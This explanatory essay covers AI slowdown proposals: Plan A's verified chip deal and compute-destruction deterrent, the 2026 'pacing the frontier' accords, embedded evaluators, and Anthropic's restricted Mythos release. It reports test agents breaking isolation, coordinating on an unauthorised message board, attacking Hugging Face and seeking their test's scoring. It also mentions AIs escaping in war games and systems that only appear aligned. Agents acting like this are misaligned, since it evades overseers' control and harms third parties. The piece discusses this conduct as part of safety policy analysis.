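Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text but is not a named author, describes the inspections in *Introducing Plan A* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then look for existing ones. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and governments can trace many of the others through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Owners then move their chips to licensed sites that the other country may inspect.

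Under Plan A, data centres that serve customers keep users' conversations private, and special equipment prevents these centres from doing large training runs. Data centres that train models publish logs of what they do. Alexander expects the equipment to take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost at less than $10 billion, and thinks monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. If a deal came before the equipment was ready, inspectors could visit every site and check by hand that the chips were cold and switched off, but customers would lose the services those chips provide.

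Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden, whereas MIRI's team want governments to find every cluster of more than 16 H100s. Plan A argues that a secret project would be too small to overtake the open ones. In one example, China hides a project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s beneath a hydroelectric power station. That is 0.25% of the roughly 200 million that Plan A's team expects the world to have at the start of 2029. The team estimates that the project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that the team disagreed about these estimates while writing and is still very unsure of them.

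Kokotajlo also argues that anyone who worries about secret projects should worry even more about the present race. If 100,000 chips in a basement were enough to reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies could do it in a few months with the chips they already have. This is a good argument against racing, but it doesn't make the deal any safer if small clusters are enough.

### Open research, closed weights

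Plan A would require "total research transparency". Anyone could see what an AI company's researchers see, including training code, model designs and experimental results, and could run the same experiments. The exceptions are customers' data and the model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. People without the weights can still use a model, but they cannot retrain it to stop refusing requests for help with, for example, a biological weapon.

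Plan A proposes this openness partly to help verify compliance. A company could cheat between monthly audits, and a few officials might mistake dangerous training for harmless safety research. Published logs would let thousands of outsiders watch at once, including rival companies, which have the expertise and motive to find violations. Openness would also make it harder for a company or president to train an AI to be secretly loyal to them.

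Ajeya Cotra of METR supports the idea from experience. In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, she describes METR's work on a report about the risk of losing control of AI, for which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta supplied information. METR had to show in advance how each question related to that risk, so it could not ask broad questions such as how a company trains its models. Company lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact anything they chose. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the material. When more people saw it, they raised many points the group had missed.

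Cotra thinks openness would help people work out what the rules should be and then make compliance almost trivial to check. She also thinks it would be very hard to achieve, because it would eliminate some of the world's most valuable trade secrets and much of America's lead. She expects governments to settle for outside auditors with better access than auditors have now. Kokotajlo would be very happy with strong auditing but, unlike some of his co-authors, does not think it would be enough.

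Openness and a slow pace also let other companies and countries catch up, which is one of the plan's aims. Without an intelligence explosion, a six-month lead is unlikely to become a decisive strategic advantage. If several countries have equally good AI, none has to fear that another is about to conquer it, and no small group controls all the most powerful systems.

### What happens if somebody breaks the deal

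Because compute keeps growing under Plan A, a race that resumed after the deal collapsed would be much faster than the present one. Plan A therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country can destroy the data centres the other has built since the deal began. New chips would stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival government. The United States would also build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, and China in one such as Canada, so that each could seize or wreck the other's data centres without attacking the other's homeland. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) had already proposed a similar form of deterrence, in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, but Plan A builds the means of sabotage into an agreement.

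Tom Davidson, who gave feedback on a draft, doubts that this would work. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to dry wood piled up inside a city while a fire burns at the gates. In the scenario, the world's compute grows about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times more compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. By that estimate, if the deal broke down, the explosion would be 25 times (5²) faster in 2033 than in 2030, and 625 times (5⁴) faster in 2040. Progress that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 14 hours in 2040.

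Rivals would have to detect cheating and respond within that time, and Davidson's greatest concern is that they would choose not to respond. The fear of retaliation that deters a nuclear first strike would here deter a country from punishing a cheat, because the cheat would destroy its data centres in return. The punishing country might also have to destroy the cheat's chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and lose its own in return. By then, these would make up most of the physical economy. China would have a further reason to hold back. In 2040 it would have a little more than half as much compute as the United States, but if both lost their new data centres, they would have to rely on older chips in storage, and the United States would have ten times as many of those.

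Kokotajlo replies that destruction is meant to do great harm to the government that orders it, since otherwise governments would threaten it over tariffs. He thinks a government that otherwise expected to lose everything would still order it. If other governments held back because the cheat's system was probably safe, several years of open research would at least have helped them judge that. This works only if governments can judge the danger correctly in the time they have, which might be a few hours by 2040. Davidson suggests letting reliable AI systems order the strikes without waiting for people. That would give AI the power to start a military attack while people were still working out whether they could trust it.

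Davidson leans towards the opposite arrangement, which would ban new data centres and chip factories and let algorithms improve slowly. Kokotajlo calls this a very reasonable alternative but prefers his own version for now. He thinks new designs are more likely than larger models to break existing safety methods, and that spare compute could allow developers to use AI that is less efficient but easier to understand. Davidson's best argument is that governments could start with his version and build more data centres later, but would find it very hard to demolish existing ones. He accepts that adding compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than changing its algorithms, and calls this the main drawback of his version. Better algorithms could also leak to secret projects.

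### Life during the slowdown

Plan A would slow AI only compared with an intelligence explosion. An AI as good as a top expert is like an extra cheap, very fast worker, and the number of these workers could double once or twice a year, as fast as factories made chips and robots. In the scenario, economic output grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33.

Growth at this speed could upset the balance of power even without superintelligence. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent. Over ten years, the ratio of American to Chinese output would rise by a factor of (2.5/2)¹⁰, or about nine. Governments in the scenario therefore limit growth to about one doubling a year by capping compute and robots and letting companies trade permits for them.

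The permits pay for a "citizens' dividend", because by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. The dividend rises from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for steep falls in prices. An economy doubling every year would grow only fourfold in those two years, so most of this 64-fold rise would have to come from something other than growth. In *Superintelligence soon*, the economic writer Pethokoukis (2026) finds the scenario's economics weak even for readers who accept its view of the technology, and wonders how far this affects the policy advice.

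Kokotajlo expects people to be rich but also confused and frightened, as new political parties and beliefs replace old ones. He thinks that even if AI progress had stopped completely in 2026, the next twenty years would have brought change on the scale of the internet, as people found new uses for existing models.

### What the extra years are for

Alignment researchers begin with AI systems they don't fully trust. Several AI systems from different companies monitor everything each system does, and teams of people and AIs keep trying to defeat the safeguards. Meanwhile, the researchers improve the training data and study how training shapes a model's goals, until they have expert-level AI that is honest in every situation they know how to test. Vast numbers of these AIs then look for alignment methods that would also work on superintelligence, and the pause continues if they fail.

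If they succeed, around 2040 governments give AI the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons and preventing coups, while people continue to make ordinary policy. In the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the authors concedes that it may be very hard to make AI wise enough for this handover, and wishes the team had thought about it more carefully.

Kokotajlo believes MIRI's researchers expect the plan to fail much earlier, when officials approve a system that only appears to be aligned. The authors also consider mistaken approval the most likely way for Plan A to fail, especially in its first years. Kokotajlo believes people could probably solve alignment if governments carried out Plan A well, but he does not expect them to solve it in time.

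### The plan's assumptions

The plan assumes that political leaders will come to see AI as a race to superintelligence that only a deal with China can stop. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project statement points out that most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also asks why a government frightened of AI companies wouldn't simply nationalise them, which voters might find easier to understand than a treaty.

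The authors also assume that warnings will come early enough. They have run about a hundred war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. In many of them, the United States and China agreed to shut AI down, but usually after a dangerous system had escaped, when it was too late to help.

In July 2026, Kokotajlo thought it about as likely as not that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The deal in the Plan A scenario begins in 2029, so by his own forecast there is about an even chance that it comes too late.

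### The alternatives

The authors compare Plan A with four other courses that an American president might choose.

| Plan | What the United States does | The authors' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| S | Joins other countries in shutting down AI development, while existing models stay in use | The agreement would probably break down before anyone had solved alignment |
| B | Slows down a little and sabotages Chinese AI to protect its lead | It risks war and still leaves too little time |
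| C | Uses up its lead on a few months of extra safety work | A few months are not enough |
| D | Lets companies race as fast as they can | Nobody would understand or control the resulting AI |

Plan S is a moratorium, and Plans B, C and D all depend on the United States staying ahead. The AI Futures Project would prefer Plan S if it believed governments could keep such a deal for decades, but it doubts they could and thinks a shutdown would achieve too little before ending. It also worries that a secret AI project would eventually overtake a world that had stopped, whereas under Plan A the open projects can speed up to stay in front. In comments on the launch post, supporters of a longer halt reply that people could use the time to raise human intelligence biologically and then make wiser decisions about AI. Kokotajlo answers that this would take at least thirty years to reach most of the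 population.

The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if they do, and compares the plan to playing Russian roulette with everyone. In about ten of the war games, players started by assuming that the United States and China wanted a deal like Plan A. These games went much better on average than the others, although a few still ended in disaster. They are weak evidence because the authors designed them and removed the hardest political step.

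### Why not dismantle the chip industry?

Some readers asked why governments determined enough to adopt Plan A would not destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them. Governments would then only have to stop a few very large plants from being rebuilt, which seems easier than policing algorithms. One of the authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but worried that 100,000 hidden chips could be decisive in a world without data centres, though they would matter little in a world full of them. By 2040 a secret project might have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and be close to automating AI research. But its chips would wear out, and it could not replace them without the factories.

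### Does openness help rivals too much?

Davidson fears that Plan A would leave China much stronger if the deal failed, because China would have the latest algorithms and nearly as much compute as the United States. He thinks a Chinese victory would probably produce a single global dictator, though he considers this risk smaller than the risk of AI takeover that the plan would prevent. Kokotajlo replies that security at American companies is so poor that China is probably already getting their algorithms.

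Another critic, commenting on the launch post, wants governments to restrict AI research as they restrict research on nuclear weapons. Companies have advanced quickly by building on one another's published ideas, most famously the transformer, so publishing everything might speed up the discovery of an algorithm that needs few chips. The authors expect publication to slow that discovery, because a company that must publish its findings at once has less reason to fund the research. They also argue that large jumps in efficiency on small amounts of compute have been rare. Another commenter raised a problem with secrecy. If American and Chinese officials were present in every laboratory and one laboratory discovered such an algorithm, both governments would have it, and either could run it without telling the other.

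### Can the deal last a decade?

A deal that began in 2029 and ran until 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Alexander notes that some past arms-control agreements were short-lived, and thinks governments should aim to finish within a decade or two. Kokotajlo expects the deal to become more stable as economies come to rely on AI, because each year governments would lose more by breaking it. But Davidson fears this reliance would also make them less willing to destroy the data centres of a country that cheats.

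*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A contains no rules or procedures for settling disagreements, short of destroying compute. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds signs in 2031 that it could build an AI that learns on the job from little data. Such an AI might be very useful but might also defeat existing safety methods. If China's regulator allowed the work, the United States could only argue, offer concessions or threaten penalties such as tariffs. Kokotajlo accepts that the process would be messy and hopes governments would create a more formal one later. The MIRI draft does create a council that can settle such questions, but either founder can block a decision.

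Richard Ngo, another critic of the scenario, argued that domestic concerns may drive AI policy more than rivalry with China. Kokotajlo has changed his mind and now agrees that the United States should begin by regulating its own companies and then ask China to do the same. He suggests making the leading companies use 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research and training, which may take about half today. He guesses that this would slow AI progress by a quarter to a half. China would catch up a little, but he expects its progress to slow as well, because Chinese companies copy so much from American ones.

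## Companies and governments setting a pace together: the proposals and accords of autumn 2026

The leading American AI companies began talking publicly about slowing down in the summer of 2026, without waiting for a treaty with China. They called this "pacing the frontier", where the frontier meant the most capable AI models of the day. By December, although no law yet required it, they had let some outside evaluators into their offices and signed an accord with the White House, and one company had postponed a training run.

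On 28 July, 1,324 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to the programmer Willison (2026). Others worked at Google DeepMind and Meta, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026).

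The statement asked for the means to slow down, not for an immediate slowdown. Dean Ball, a signatory quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, said that most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, with progress still much faster than it was at the time. Pacing in this sense limits how much AI development speeds up, and is far less restrictive than a moratorium.

The employees turned to the government because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating.

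### The break-in at Hugging Face

The same month, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, could hack into computers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the outside world, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 of them had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how OpenAI would score the test.

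In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he did not treat this one as a single company's failure.

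The incident is good evidence that large groups of agents can pursue a goal their developers did not set, and that a leading company did not isolate its tests adequately. It is weaker evidence for Amodei's forecast, which depends on how fast hacking skills improve. A company could also respond by isolating its tests properly, without slowing development. Amodei's case for slowing down therefore rests more on his other reason, that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors.

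Data that OpenAI published in November support his claim of an acceleration. The data track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

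### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei's precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.
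2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did. The other two need other companies and governments.

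Amodei did not think a slowdown made sense in 2023, when others first called for one. The models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time for alignment.

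Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, posted "Dario is right" (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). Altman also said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to keep people confident in American companies (Bloomberg, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026).

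Agreeing on evaluators was easier than agreeing on how to pace AI. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three pacing proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find out how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone get every leading developer to agree on a method.

Competition law is also an obstacle, because it generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, as cartels do to raise prices. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver that would let companies discuss safety. Governments would have to permit the talks but not join them. Constantin points out that the European Union could not grant a similar waiver, because it abolished individual exemptions in 2004 and the only safe harbour it has since offered for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. A law that imposed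 the same limits on every company would largely avoid this problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which all six companies signed. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

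According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the companies promised four layers of oversight, including internal controls, independent audits and scrutiny by their boards. These promises cover how companies check their models but set no limit on how fast they develop them.

Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Robles reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

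In December the administration announced that the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Missing a deadline would embarrass a company but would not break any law.

The value of an audit also depends on the auditor. In *Schellman CEO*, published in Fortune, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors, a gap described in the headline as the deal's "giant loophole". Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would profit from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited. The question is still fair, because a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can choose a lenient one.

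### What the evaluators could see

Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic argues that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the private evidence and tell the public what they conclude from it. They should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

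The arrangement's first large test came on 5 November, when METR published its estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR explains that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

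METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions existed and which findings depended on them. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check METR's reasoning. Even with full access, METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence, so access alone may not enable evaluators to tell how dangerous a model is.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. The programme's protocols cover on-site work in a secure environment, conflicts of interest, disputes, and waiting periods before publication. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, staff from the nonprofit research lab will spend six weeks at OpenAI reviewing the tests it uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating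 in its models.

This is much narrower than what Altman had promised. Safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. But OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the pilot plausibly does satisfy the accord. If so, the accord's standard was easier to meet than the one Altman had set two weeks before signing.

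### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out what a federal law should contain. Lifland (2026) quotes most of the details in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published Plan A.

| Principle | What the law would do |
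|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Make companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government agencies or organisations they license |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly the access that employees have |
| Speed limit | Make companies wait before they use a new model to improve future ones |
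| Pacing the frontier | Block models that reach set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security |

The government could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or releasing it. The first two powers matter because the danger Amodei fears most, AI that builds better AI, would arise inside companies before customers saw anything. He wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

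The speed limit is the newest idea. Companies already use AI for much of the routine work of building AI, such as writing code to filter data, and Amodei does not want to forbid that. But he thinks no company should attempt what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, without anyone understanding the process. To keep companies away from it, he suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

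Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but criticizes much else in Amodei's essay.

Anthropic adopted a shorter wait without a law requiring it. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The company calls this an experiment and may lengthen the wait. The wording would still allow Anthropic to use the model for safety research during the wait.

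Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and paused the general release of new frontier models. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if its security was still not good enough in January.

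### How much time the waits would buy

The relative size of these delays depends on how often a company produces a significantly better model. The table shows each delay as a share of the time between models, for three assumed intervals.

| Delay | New model every 3 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's wait) | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| 6 weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 46% | 23% | 12% |
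| 60 days (proposed for law) | 66% | 33% | 16% |
| 90 days (proposed for law) | 99% | 49% | 25% |

The two waits would recur with every new model, while the pretraining delay happened once. If new models came every six months, Anthropic's researchers would go without their best model for 8 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time under a 90-day rule.

The time gained is less than the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose research goes *s* times as fast with the new model. In a wait of *w* days, the company does work that would have taken *w*/*s* days with the new model, so it loses *w*(1 − 1/*s*) days. If each model makes research a quarter faster, *s* is 1.25, and a 14-day wait delays the company by about three days, while a 90-day wait delays it by 18. Over six generations of models, the total delay is about 17 days with 14-day waits and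 108 days with 90-day waits.

Lifland reached similar figures with a detailed model of AI progress. If companies observed a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027 and applied it to every small improvement, AI would fully automate AI research about two months later than otherwise, and would be able to do nearly all white-collar work about three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. All of these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and Lifland calls it generous to assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

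The same model estimates that the six-week pretraining delay gained only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run, but research continued throughout, so the company lost less than six weeks of progress. The delay seems more useful as time for security work, its stated purpose. It is hard to judge that work by the number of issues fixed, since one serious flaw can matter more than thousands of trivial ones.

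In his September essay, Amodei spoke of gaining a year or two. By Lifland's estimates, even the wait Amodei wants written into law would gain less than half a year. He would reach his target only if the agency greatly lengthened the wait or the fifth principle held back models for many months.

### Bills in Congress and talks between governments

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, apart from the Sanders and Casar bill to ban superintelligence. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

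- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

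The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's principles, but most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. Amodei estimated that a swarm that could take over the internet was six to twelve months away, a period that would end in September 2027, ten months earlier.

Talks with China have produced a way to communicate but no published limits on AI. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Amodei welcomed the channel in his second essay. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports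 in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). An incident channel is useful even between governments that distrust each other, because one government could mistake a rogue swarm for a deliberate attack by the other.

On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek a broader agreement called the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026). Amodei's second essay appeared the same day, and two of the compact's themes, disclosure and independent checks, match his first three principles. Burnham has indicated that a British AI law should wait for international principles.

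The table shows how much force each measure had in early December 2026.

| Measure | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six companies | Signed but voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Under way, on terms each company accepted |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Voluntary experiment |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Frontier companies in the United States | Proposal for a law |
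| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | AI developers in the United States | Not enacted |
| Dialogue and incident channel | United States and China | Announced, with no published limits on AI |
| Manchester Compact | G20 members | British proposal |

### What pacing depends on

Pacing requires companies that would accept restraint if their rivals did too. Their public statements suggest they would, but such statements are easy to make. Anthropic's behaviour is more informative. It accepted 14 days of restraint on its own while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone. A company that wanted restraint but feared falling behind would act this way, though a company that wanted only the reputation for restraint might do the same.

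Outsiders must also be able to confirm that companies keep their commitments. A waiting period should be easier to check than most safety promises, because an evaluator with real access could see which models the researchers are using. Deciding which models count as significantly more capable is harder, because companies improve them in many small steps, and under a voluntary rule the company makes that decision itself. OpenAI's pilot, which gives Transluce six weeks to examine alignment tests, would not be enough to monitor a waiting period.

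The last requirement is that a modest delay makes a real difference to safety. Amodei thinks careful work can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence. A delay of months is valuable if Amodei is right about alignment, but if Lifland is right it achieves little unless it leads to a longer one.

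### Is it far too little?

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days. He generously assumes that no progress happens during the waits, so on his own premises the true gain would be smaller. He compares Amodei to a driver near the Grand Canyon in thick fog who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the only safe course is to stop.

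Häggström wants companies to stop even if their rivals carry on, a position its supporters call SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Vitalik Buterin and Mowshowitz have criticised his arguments. A company that stopped alone would gain the world little time directly, since its rivals are close behind. The case for SURA therefore depends mostly on whether the shock of a company stopping would move governments and the public.

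Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because it would give up great benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he defends his six-week delay as "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is a large sacrifice for a company in a close race, but Häggström's complaint is about how much the world gains, and Lifland's estimate of a few days supports him.

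Lifland also disagrees about method. He would cap the compute that companies use for AI research, instead of blocking models that pass a capability threshold before their safety has caught up. Nobody can yet judge reliably whether safety has caught up, whereas officials could measure compute. He still thinks the government should have the power to block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own business.

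### Self-interest, and who sets the pace

Companies may also have commercial reasons to slow down. Albergotti argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (2026) that spending billions on a race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch. Ortutay reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. A shared slowdown would let it save money without falling behind its competitors. But investors also press for new products, and The Straits Times took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of that pressure.

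Amodei answers that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract staff and customers until others copy them. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is then running two races at once and drawing its rivals into both, which isn't worthwhile if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He thinks Anthropic's record is mixed. Self-interest makes voluntary pacing fragile, though it doesn't make pacing a bad policy. A company that slows down when it has little to lose by doing so may speed up when it has more to lose.

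These companies' right to choose is also open to question. Their decisions affect people who never elected them, and the White House Accord left most of the work to the companies. Amodei agrees that society must have a say, and says slower progress would give the public more time to deliberate. In his second essay, he calls for a law that could overrule companies like his own. Until Congress passes one, Anthropic can decide for itself how long to wait.

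### China

A slowdown that covers only American companies helps Chinese ones catch up. Amodei replies that the United States has other ways to hold China back, chiefly export controls on chips, and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. His argument is plausible for delays of weeks or months.

Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same lead. If making superintelligence safe takes many years and America's lead is much shorter, the United States can't finish the work by slowing down unilaterally. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an agreement such as Plan A or MIRI's halt. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei lists global coordination as his third step but says much less about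 it than about domestic law. Both would start with many of the same measures, including evaluators and waiting periods, but their approaches would diverge once the American lead ran out.

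## Giving defenders a head start: the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Another form of coordination is based on the assumption that dangerous AI capabilities will spread. The first developer to reach such a capability shares it with defenders so they can strengthen their defences before attackers have it. Anthropic tried this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into software.

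### Differential development and the head start

Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* described "differential technological development", the principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones, so that technologies arrive in a safer order. For molecular nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack with it, because after that it would be very hard to stop the technology from spreading further.

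Buterin's 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* sets out defensive acceleration, or "d/acc", which puts more weight on speeding up protection, for example through better vaccines, cleaner indoor air and more secure software. Buterin also distrusts plans to make the world safe by giving a small group control, and "decentralisation" is one of the meanings he gives the "d".

The key quantity is the head start, the time between careful developers reaching a capability and others reaching it. In that time, defenders must find the weaknesses, fix them and deploy the fixes. If only the careful developers slowed down, the head start would shrink.

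### Who got access

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to eleven partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also promised up to $100 million of free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026).

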